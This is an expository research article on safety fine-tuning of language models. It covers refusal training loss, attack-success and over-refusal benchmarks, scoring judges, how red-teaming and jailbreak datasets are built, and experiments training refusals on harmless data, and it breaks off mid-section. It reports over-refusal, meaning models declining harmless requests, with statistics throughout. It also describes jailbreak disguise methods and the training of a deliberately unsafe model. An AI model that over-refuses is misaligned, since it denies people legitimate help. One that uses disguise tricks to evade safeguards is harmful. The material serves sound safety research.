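# What safety fine-tuning on harmful-prompt datasets teaches a language model, and whether simpler data would do

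## How safety fine-tuning works and three accounts of what it teaches

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers usually use a harmful-prompt dataset, which pairs malicious requests with the safe replies the model should give. These datasets take a lot of work to build, and researchers disagree about what a model learns from them. It may learn which requests are harmful and why. It may learn little more than how to word a refusal. Or it may already recognise harm well enough before fine-tuning, and the data only make it more likely to refuse.

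A chat model is trained in several rounds. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in a very large body of text from the words before it (strictly, each token, which is often only part of a word). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions. In the second round, instruction tuning, developers train it on instructions and questions paired with good answers, and it starts to behave like an assistant.

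Instruction tuning alone does little to make the model refuse harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA model only on general-purpose instructions, then read its first 50 replies to a set of malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. They argue that such a model becomes easier to misuse as it gets better at following instructions. Safety fine-tuning addresses this, either as a third round of training or, as in their experiments, by mixing safety examples into the instruction data. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The dispute over harmful-prompt datasets mostly concerns a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning.

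### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given reply to a given prompt, word by word. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the words of the target reply. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how improbable the model found the next correct word, given the prompt and the correct words before it.

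One prompt in the data of Bianchi and colleagues is a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The target reply opens "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot provide information", then mentions the law and the burglary, and ends with an offer to help with something legal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, because it is much more likely to begin the guide. That word adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. Given "I'm", the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.3, which adds 1.2. Much later, after "breaking into someone's", the word "house" has a probability of 0.9 and adds only 0.1. Training raises all these probabilities, and in this example most of the possible reduction in loss is in the opening words, where the model's predictions were worst.

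The model is thus trained to predict every word of the reply, "sorry" as much as "law", given the prompt. It is not trained to predict the prompt itself. The model is given only prompts paired with replies, without the label "harmful" that a classifier would get, so anything it learns about harm must come from regularities across many such pairs.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe safety fine-tuning as learning a mapping from a prompt to a reply that encodes "whether and how" the model should answer. The loss does not separate whether from how, but experimenters can do so by dividing the reply, as Kim and Kim do, into a refusal statement, which is a stock sentence of non-compliance, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, leave out the rationale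 when they train vision-language models, which are language models joined to an image encoder. Their whole target is "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", without a full stop or an end-of-reply marker, so the model can finish the reply in its own way. The loss has the same form, but the target gives no reason for the refusal that the model could learn from.

### Attack success and over-refusal

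The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of declining. In a slightly simplified version of the definition that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give, it is

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ))

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to the i-th of N prompts, and c is 1 if the reply carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is safer. Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

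On a test with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, a model that declines all 200 has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible, and an over-refusal rate of 100%, the worst possible. A second model that answers 4 of the harmful prompts and declines 8 of the harmless ones has rates of 4% and 8%. The first model scores better on attack success alone, but in *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a model that declines everything "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

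Real models show a milder version of this. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 98.9% of one set of harmful prompts and 25% of one set of harmless ones. With SSD, one of the methods compared, it refused 99.8% of the harmful prompts and 67% of the harmless ones. Results on the harmful prompts alone would have shown a small improvement.

Several tests recur in this literature. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), consists of about 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Researchers still use it widely, though its prompts are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts. Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories, all of which they checked for overlap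 and for refusal by the major providers' models. HarmBench covers 510 behaviours, 110 of them with images. WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is mainly a training set, but it includes a held-out test of 2,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safety training) and 250 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

XSTest and OKTest measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them as little as possible. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They listed over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand. Its test set has 300 questions.

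Two tests are designed for vision-language models. *FigStep* (2023) puts 500 harmful questions into pictures as printed text. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 5,040 text-image pairs in 13 scenarios. Its pictures supply the harmful word, and the written questions refer only to "this product" or something similar.

### How researchers score a reply

Both rates depend on how each reply is classified, and a study can easily produce thousands of replies. The quick method is string matching, in which a program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "an AI language model".

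A program that detects refusals by matching listed phrases sometimes counts an answer as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and their matcher counted the answer as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Checking only the start of the reply helps. In the audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all 54 replies that opened with a listed phrase were true refusals, and the four errors all had the phrase inside a substantive answer. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a matcher that searched the whole reply agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 replies and counted too many refusals.

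On harmful prompts, the more damaging error is the opposite one, because string matching counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies, most of them to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (no help to the attacker) to 1. String matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than the human raters did on average, because many replies avoided an explicit refusal but offered nothing useful. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of the reply can also change string-matched success rates by up to 30%.

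This matters a lot for experiments that change the wording of refusals. Kim and Kim trained a model on rationales alone and print its reply to a question about blowing up a house. The reply begins "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and gives no instructions. A matcher that uses a typical list of refusal phrases would miss those opening words and could count the reply as a successful attack. Refusals are easiest for a matcher to detect when the model has learned to start every one with the same sentence.

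The alternative is a judge, a second model that reads the prompt and the reply and decides. HarmBench comes with a classifier that its makers trained for this purpose. StrongREJECT gives a general-purpose model a set of scoring questions and combines the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A reply rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 2 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.5, the average of the two ratings after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 (0.75 and 0.25). The judge's instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), are to "err on the side of giving higher scores", but in the study by Souly and colleagues the judge's average score was only 0.012 higher than the human average.

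Some judges are less accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on the same human-labelled replies. On a set of 400, StrongREJECT's method agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. On a harder set with no outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the jailbreaks it counted as successful had failed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found a wider spread. On 596 labelled replies, the HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, with some false alarms, while three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that judges give weight to politeness and formatting at the expense of safety.

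A judge's standard of harm can also differ from the researchers'. Wang and colleagues first tried a safety classifier but went back to string matching, because the classifier did not count some of the sensitive topics in their tests as harmful and so reported lower attack success. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it refused to classify 11 replies. It also labelled only 72.5% of one Llama 2 model's replies to unsafe prompts as full refusals, compared with 97.5% by hand labelling and 95.5% by string matching. So a judge is not always more accurate than string matching. Attack success rates from two studies with different scorers are hardly comparable, and a difference within one study using the same scorer deserves more trust.

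### Three accounts of what the model learns

The suspicion that this kind of training teaches little goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of much more heavily trained products. They took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

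Thirteen examples can hardly cover what is harmful, so the model must have already known most of that. But the test was small, and the model handled only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely. It did worse where the intent was implicit. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises it for leaving "knowledge" and "format" undefined. In the case of refusals, the hypothesis could cover either a habit of opening with "I'm sorry", which is a format, or a readiness to decline, which is arguably something else. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also points out that earlier studies had supported the hypothesis only to a degree.

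We can therefore distinguish three accounts of what the data teach. The knowledge account is that the data teach the model which requests are harmful and why. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that detailed reasons that refer to law and ethics might add safety knowledge to the data. The style account is that the data mainly teach how a safe reply sounds, especially in its first few words. The refusal-tendency account is that the data make the model more willing to refuse, and the model decides what to refuse using what it already knew about harm. Wang and colleagues say that instruction tuning creates a "compliance bias" because the assistant does what the user asks in almost all the examples, and that including some refusals counteracts this bias.

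A finding by Bianchi and colleagues makes the third account initially somewhat plausible. When they asked models whether they agreed with hateful claims, even the model trained without safety data answered safely. But when they told that model to write an argument for such a claim, it gave unsafe replies. The model could apparently tell, to some extent, that the claims were objectionable, but this didn't stop it from arguing for them. Still, disagreeing with a claim is easier than recognising a dangerous request.

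The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when experimenters change the data or the test.

| Change | Knowledge account | Style account | Refusal-tendency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful prompts and attach refusals to harmless ones | Most of the safety gain disappears | Much of the gain remains, if the refusal wording stays | Much of the gain remains, if refusals stay frequent enough, and they fall mainly on harmful requests |
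| Remove the reasons from the replies | The model becomes worse at telling harmful from harmless | Little changes, if the opening words stay | Little changes |
| Cut the number of examples | Safety falls as fewer kinds of harm remain in the data | A few examples suffice | Little changes, if refusals keep the same share of the data |
| Test on unfamiliar requests | Safety weakens away from the topics in the data | Safety fails where something steers the reply away from its usual opening | Safety reaches as far as the model's earlier sense of harm |

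The style and refusal-tendency accounts share much of the table's predictions, so an experiment that swaps the prompts or drops the reasons mainly tests the knowledge account. Telling the other two apart requires varying the wording while holding fixed the proportion of training examples whose target is a refusal, or the reverse. Each account could also be partly true. The starting model matters too. Kim and Kim begin with base models, which have no earlier safety training. The vision-language models of Wang and colleagues inherit whatever safety training their language part received, which makes it more likely that the data will appear only to reactivate earlier training.

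### Shortcuts

Under any of the three accounts, the model may learn to refuse based on a shortcut, which is a surface feature of the training prompts, such as a single word, that the model uses in place of their meaning. If "kill" appears in the training data only in requests whose target reply is a refusal, then refusing whenever "kill" appears lowers the loss as much as understanding the request would. Kim and Kim describe this by treating a prompt as the sum of two signals, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), one for its meaning and one for its surface wording. They intend this as a way of thinking and don't claim that the network stores the two separately.

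Under the knowledge account, a shortcut means that the model has learned the wrong boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Under the style account, a cue word triggers the stock opening of a refusal. Under the refusal-tendency account, the model's sense of harm from before fine-tuning may already depend partly on particular words, and the resulting mistakes show up more often once the model refuses more readily.

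Röttger and colleagues attribute the over-refusals they found to this sort of "lexical overfitting", though they could not check this against the Llama 2 training data, which Meta had not published. Shi and colleagues used the internals of two chat models to estimate how much a word like "kill" contributed when the models classified sentences as safe or unsafe. It contributed much the same amount whether the sentence was about killing a person or a Python process. This is fair evidence that the models use a shortcut in classification, but somewhat weaker evidence about refusals, since the models were not answering the questions. A low attack success rate on AdvBench cannot expose the problem, because its prompts are harmful in both meaning and wording, and a model that reacts to either will refuse them. Exposing it requires harmless prompts that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest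 and OKTest.

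## How harmful-prompt datasets are built and what they cost

Researchers have made few open datasets for training a model to be safe. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 were intended only for evaluation, and just six consisted of good example conversations for training. Companies mostly keep their own training data private, even leading developers that let anyone download their models, according to *WildTeaming at Scale*. The public record therefore comes largely from academic groups and one early Anthropic release that many of them have reused.

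### Attacks written by paid people

In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 conversations in which paid workers tried to make its models misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. They told the workers to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each worker chose a topic, wrote a short plan and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

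Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which worked out to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Those on Upwork earned $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 a conversation. They say engineers' time and computing raise the cost at least tenfold, which brings the whole dataset to at least $600,000, or about $15 a conversation.

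The conversations are less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and a few used templates to save time, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. No one tried to get the models to write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful kind of attack, but the released data doesn't include it.

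These conversations can't serve directly as examples of refusal, because the replies come from the models under attack and many are harmful. Someone has to add safe replies, as Bianchi and colleagues did for their 2,483 training examples. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), Bianchi's team reworded prompts from Anthropic's set as instructions and had a language model write the replies. Such reuse has become normal. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in Röttger and colleagues' review, 34 take some or all of their content from older ones.

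### Labels on safe and unsafe replies

Other datasets put most of their human work into judging replies. The choice between two replies in Anthropic's interface was already a judgement of this kind. Anthropic collected similar choices about helpfulness, and researchers call the resulting preference data HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Developers train a scoring model R on such choices, so that for a prompt x and two replies a and b

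p(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, a) − R(x, b)))

If two replies score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness scorer on choices from 17,739 attacks on a single model.

For the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 16,851 prompts from the openings of Anthropic's conversations and from a Chinese safety dataset, and had a language model answer each one several times. Seventy full-time workers checked the resulting 99,734 question-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm. On average, more than three workers judged each pair, which gave 333,963 labels. The workers also ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a thorough answer to a criminal's question could rank first for helpfulness and last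 for harmlessness.

A contractor tested about 200 candidates for the labelling work and hired those who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers then inspected at least a tenth of the data and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. For two weeks they rejected every batch. Agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to about 90% over two months, partly because the researchers had replaced one broad judgement of harm with 14 yes-or-no questions. The workers earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, which is about twice Beijing's minimum wage or more. If all seventy worked full time for those two months, they would have worked roughly 24,000 hours and earned between $170,000 and $220,000 in total, not including the contractor's own charges.

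A year later, the same Peking University group needed only 28 workers, at similar wages, for *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Language models wrote nearly 78% of the dataset's 44,600 prompts. The researchers gave the models guidelines and example prompts for each of 19 kinds of harm and asked for versions at three levels of severity. They defined minor harm as brief and fixable without outside help, and severe harm as affecting whole groups and requiring national or international resources to fix. People and AI then labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs together.

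In supervised fine-tuning, developers can use these labels only indirectly, to pick out safe replies or balance topics. The labels matter more for training scorers and safety classifiers.

### Prompts written by machines

Röttger and colleagues count 21 datasets written entirely by language models among the 102 that appeared from 2023 onwards. A few much larger datasets combine model-written text with material from people.

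*WildTeaming at Scale* describes how one such dataset, WildJailbreak, was built. The researchers started with 16,854 prompts from two public collections of real chats. A moderation tool had flagged these chats, and a lightly safety-trained model had answered the prompts harmfully. The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tricks for disguising harmful requests. GPT-4 searched the rest for more, and merging near-duplicates left about 5,700 tricks. Another model then combined tricks from the list to disguise plain harmful requests, and two automatic filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. The finished dataset has 262,000 prompts with replies. Some prompts are plainly harmful, some are harmful but disguised, and the rest are harmless prompts that resemble one kind or the other.

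*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) needs almost no human writing. It starts from 14 harm categories in Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. A Llama model without the usual safety training writes scenarios for these categories. In an invented, mild example for defamation, a café is losing customers to a new rival. From this scenario the model creates a persona, a competitive café owner in debt, and then related personas, such as the owner's brother, to reach situations outside the original list. Playing the owner, the model writes a prompt: "Write a review saying the café across the road gave me food poisoning. I've never eaten there."

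Llama Guard then checks the prompt and discards it if it is safe. A second filter uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare the prompt with the rest of the set, and removes it if a similarly worded request about a bakery is already there. Finally, GPT-4o-mini follows a template to write a reply that identifies the harm, refers to law or ethics, and offers some useful help. In this case the reply might decline to make a false accusation, mention defamation, and offer to write an advert for the owner's café. The finished training pair consists of the prompt and reply, without the scenario or persona.

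This process produced 26,311 examples. Wu and colleagues made a second set of 18,773 by disguising prompts with six known jailbreak methods and keeping only the versions that got past Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much checking still needs people

As the writing has moved to machines, the human part of the work has shrunk.

| Dataset | Human writing | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming set, Ganguli and colleagues | All the attacks | Three reviewers for each of 1,000 conversations |
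| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | Prompts from earlier datasets | Labels on every pair, with repeat inspections |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues | Guidelines and example prompts | Labels made jointly with AI |
| WildJailbreak, *WildTeaming at Scale* | Real chats and 35 tricks listed by hand | About 200 chat prompts read at the start |
| TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues | The method and its templates | Three specialists rating a sample of 50 instructions |

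In *SafeAligner*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a rare figure for how long checking takes. They collected 1,171 harmful requests from six open datasets. Their method needs both a safe and a harmful reply to each request, so GPT-4 wrote the safe ones and a model deliberately made unsafe wrote the harmful ones. Six people then checked the results in pairs, keeping an item if both members of the pair found it valid and discussing it if they disagreed. After about six hours each, they had kept 628 items. That is about 36 hours of work in total, or a little under two minutes per item read and about three and a half minutes per item kept. An item could fail because its "harmful" reply was harmless, so the losses don't show that GPT-4 was often unsafe.

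At that pace, reading TRIDENT's main set would take about 800 hours and reading WildJailbreak about 8,000. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid on Upwork, that would cost about $16,000 for TRIDENT and $160,000 for WildJailbreak. The true costs are probably somewhat lower, because these sets have only one reply per prompt. But a full human check of WildJailbreak could still easily cost more than Anthropic paid all its attackers, so machine-written data is cheap only if most of it goes unread.

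Small samples can easily miss faults. Even if all 50 instructions in the TRIDENT check had come from TRIDENT itself, a fault in 2% of the data would have had a 36% chance of not turning up (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Automatic filters also miss harms. Llama Guard supplies TRIDENT's starting categories and also decides which prompts stay, so prompts about a harm it does not recognise are dropped even if one of the personas led to them. Ji and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of a weak model's answers in several categories, including terrorism and privacy, where people, GPT-4 and their own classifier all judged at least half of the answers harmful. WildJailbreak also used OpenAI's tool to select chats. To try to reduce such misses, it included chats in which the tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply.

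People make mistakes too. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell dangerous instructions from useless ones.

### Costs other than money

The work also exposes people to disturbing text. Before starting, Ganguli and colleagues sought advice from professionals who protect content moderators. They warned workers about the content and let attackers choose their own topics. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They were paid by the hour because quotas add to the stress. In a survey, reviewers' average ratings were 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid" on a scale from 0 to 4, and several said they enjoyed the work.

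These ratings are reassuring about that particular job, but they come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 freelancers who were in regular contact with the company's researchers. The BeaverTails workers spent eight hours a day, five days a week, on material that was more than half unsafe, and a short survey of freelancers can't show how months of such work affect people. If a model generates the harmful requests, people don't have to invent them, but checkers still have to read them.

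Building these datasets is also hard because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues left the word undefined and let each worker decide. Three reviewers later rated how successful 1,000 of the attacks were. Agreement among the reviewers and the worker who made the attack was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest agreement was 0.55, among the reviewers alone on a yes-or-no verdict.

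Ji and colleagues had similar disputes while building BeaverTails. The research team and the annotators disagreed about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. They settled these questions with a rulebook. Under it, a wildly false account of 6 January 2021 is safe, because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. But the section on violence and crime includes "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations", which many people would regard as ordinary politics. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

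The required 90% agreement therefore measures how well the workers had learned the rulebook, and people in general may agree much less. This matters most under the knowledge account, because the model would then also learn the rulebook's more debatable choices from the data. The rulebook has less influence under the refusal-tendency account.

Publishing the data also carries a risk. Ganguli and colleagues noted that others could use their conversations to train a harmful model. They decided that the benefits were greater but regretted making the choice "in a vacuum", without a neutral forum to discuss it. Huang and colleagues made their unsafe model this way, by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 harmful questions and answers from an earlier dataset. The risk is greater for preference data, which need unsafe replies for comparison. A dataset for supervised fine-tuning can leave those out,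 although its disguised prompts may still work as jailbreaks.

### The makers' case for curation

The makers believe that a model needs to see many kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues found that existing datasets concentrate on a few, such as violent crime and sexual content, and they argue that such imbalances "limit LLMs' ability to acquire comprehensive safety knowledge". This is the knowledge account almost word for word. They measured how evenly each dataset covers 100 categories of malicious intent with the entropy

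H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i. TRIDENT's main set scores 6.21 and Anthropic's red-teaming prompts 5.51. Since an even spread over n categories has an entropy of log₂ n, these scores correspond to about 74 and 46 equally common categories. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts, however, so the scores depend on its reading of them.

People can aim for the same breadth when writing prompts by hand. For *LLM360 K2* (2025), an openly documented language model, six annotators wrote about 1,200 prompts across more than 120 categories, including region-specific harms. Language coverage is a larger gap, since 113 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed are only in English.

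Pham and colleagues tested whether spreading safety examples evenly across categories of harm makes a model safer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, chosen either at random or evenly across categories. With 150 safety examples, the attack success rate was 27.4% for random choice and 23.4% for even choice, though the two methods' results overlapped somewhat across repeated runs. With 500, the rates were 8.7% and 8.4%. Balance seems to help a little when examples are scarce. But a random draw from a varied pool already covers many topics, so the test provides little evidence about datasets that leave out whole categories.

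*WildTeaming at Scale* is mainly concerned with variety of phrasing. It reports an average of 6.3 tricks per prompt in real chats, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 in three earlier training sets, including HH-RLHF and the data of Bianchi and colleagues. It concludes that models trained on the earlier sets remain vulnerable to disguised requests. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the chats were selected for prompts that had already succeeded against a model. Still, varied wording gives a model fewer chances to rely on a shortcut.

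WildJailbreak also deliberately includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Suppose a user writes, "Write a review saying the café across the road gave me food poisoning. I ate there on Friday and was ill all weekend." This is nearly the same as the earlier request, except that the complaint is honest. A dataset with only the dishonest version does nothing to discourage the model from refusing both. If the dataset also includes the honest version with a helpful reply, refusing at the words "food poisoning" raises the loss. TRIDENT's first filter removes such prompts by design, so a model trained on TRIDENT must learn the difference from other data. A model needs examples of when to answer even if it already knows what harm is and training only makes it readier to refuse.

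## Experiments that replace the harmful prompts with harmless ones

Under the knowledge account, a dataset without harmful prompts should do little for safety. Wang and colleagues tested this on vision-language models. They first altered an existing dataset, VLGuard, one feature at a time. Then they trained models to refuse 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, with no harmful prompts in the data. The models became far better at refusing harmful requests that included images.

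### The VLGuard dataset

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues built VLGuard in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) because open vision-language models were less safe than the language models inside them. The language model Vicuna 7B answered 9.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions, while LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which combines Vicuna with an image encoder and was trained further on images, answered 26.5%.

The training set has 2,000 images from existing collections, 977 of them harmful and 1,023 harmless. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images as input, wrote the questions and replies. Each harmless image has an ordinary question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. For a picture of a beer, for example, the ordinary question is what brand it is, and the harmful one is how to make a fake ID to buy it. Each harmful image, such as a hateful meme, has one question, and the reply explains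 what is wrong with the picture. In total there are about 3,000 question-answer pairs, and roughly 2,000 of the answers are refusals.

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard together with 5,000 examples from its original training data. Attack success on FigStep fell from 90.4% to 0%. The model answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions before safety training and 80.8% after it, but only 41.6% when the 5,000 original examples were left out. Other researchers have since found shortcuts in models trained on VLGuard.

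The same study included two smaller experiments. In one, Zong and colleagues left everything related to privacy out of the training data, and the model still declined all the harmful privacy images in the test, so the data apparently don't have to include every kind of harm. In the other, they replaced VLGuard with the text-only safety data of Bianchi and colleagues. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 6.45% to 0%, but on FigStep it only fell to 87%. They concluded that vision-language models need safety data with images. The second experiment doesn't show whether the images or questions have to be harmful, because text-only data contain no examples of refusing when there is a picture.

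### Changing VLGuard one feature at a time

Wang and colleagues listed the features of VLGuard that might make it work and removed each in turn. They trained four models from the LLaVA family, adding 5,000 ordinary examples each time.

The paired questions under a harmless image might teach the model to tell good requests from bad ones. To test this, one experiment split the pairs into separate conversations ("single turns"), and another dropped the harmless questions altogether ("unsafe pairs only"). The harmful pictures might teach the model what visual harm looks like, so a third experiment replaced VLGuard's images with random harmless ones. Two more experiments changed the reasons in the refusals. One replaced every refusal with the same stock sentence. The other used refusals generated from harmless questions, with the fixed opening "because it goes against my programming to", so the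 reasons had nothing to do with the harm.

These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

| Safety data | Attack success on MM-SafetyBench | Attack success on FigStep | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37% | 100% | 92.0% | 75.5% |
| VLGuard | 0.18% | 0% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| Single turns | 0.18% | 0% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Unsafe pairs only | 0.18% | 0% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
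| Unrelated images | 0.18% | 0% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| One stock refusal | 0.12% | 0% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Irrelevant reasons | 0.12% | 0% | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| VLGuard without ordinary examples | 0.05% | 0% | 52.0% | 99.0% |

No alteration made this model noticeably less safe when given pictures. Only leaving out the 5,000 ordinary examples had a large effect. This raised the share of refusals in the training data to about two-thirds, and the model then refused almost half of XSTest's harmless questions, even though VLGuard itself was unchanged. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that the proportion of refusals matters more than their quality.

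The one clear exception was the LLaVA model built on Llama 3 8B. Unrelated images left attack success on FigStep at 38.4%, while every other version brought it to 0%. The same model refused 83.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, the same as before the safety training. The harmful pictures seemed to matter for this model.

The other results are also less conclusive than they look. Attack success is so close to zero in every version that the two picture tests can't reveal small differences between them. Every version also kept some harmful prompts. For instance, swapping the images leaves the 1,023 harmful written questions in place, so the model can still learn from those.

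### Refusing harmless medical questions

Wang and colleagues therefore made a dataset with nothing harmful in it. They took one question from each of 2,000 conversations in LLaVA-Med, a collection of questions and answers about medical images, and replaced its answer with the stock refusal. A typical example might pair a chest X-ray and a question about which lung looks abnormal with the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They then added 5,000 ordinary examples with normal answers.

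The stock refusal has no end-of-reply token. With r₁, …, r_m for its tokens and x for the image and question, the loss on a refusal example is

L = −Σₜ₌₁ᵐ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Normally the sum would have one more term, −log p(end | x, r₁, …, r_m). With it, the model would learn from 2,000 identical refusals to always stop after "request". Wang and colleagues left this term out to reduce overfitting.

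Leaving the reason out of the refusals also shows what the model adds by itself. One test picture showed drugs with the phrase "purchase illegal drugs", and the written request was for a way to do this activity with cryptocurrency without leaving a trace. LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave the stock refusal, then discussed illegal drugs and the legal consequences of buying them. No refusal in its medical data had mentioned drugs, the law or any other reason for refusing. Yi-VL-6B, a model from a different family, only told the user to consult a professional.

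The results for the four models in this test were as follows:

| Model | MM-SafetyBench attack success, before → after | FigStep attack success, before → after | Harmful XSTest questions refused: before / medical refusals / VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 96.37% → 5.60% | 100% → 0.20% | 75.5% / 82.0% / 96.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 97.80% → 1.79% | 99.80% → 0% | 84.5% / 90.5% / 97.0% |
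| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51% → 3.57% | 99.60% → 3.20% | 41.5% / 67.0% / 93.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral 7B | 99.88% → 2.61% | 100% → 0% | 58.5% / 65.5% / 89.5% |

Training without any harmful prompts reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench to between 1.79% and 5.60%. This was most of the reduction achieved with VLGuard, which brought the rate below 0.4% for all four models.

### Did the models just refuse more of everything?

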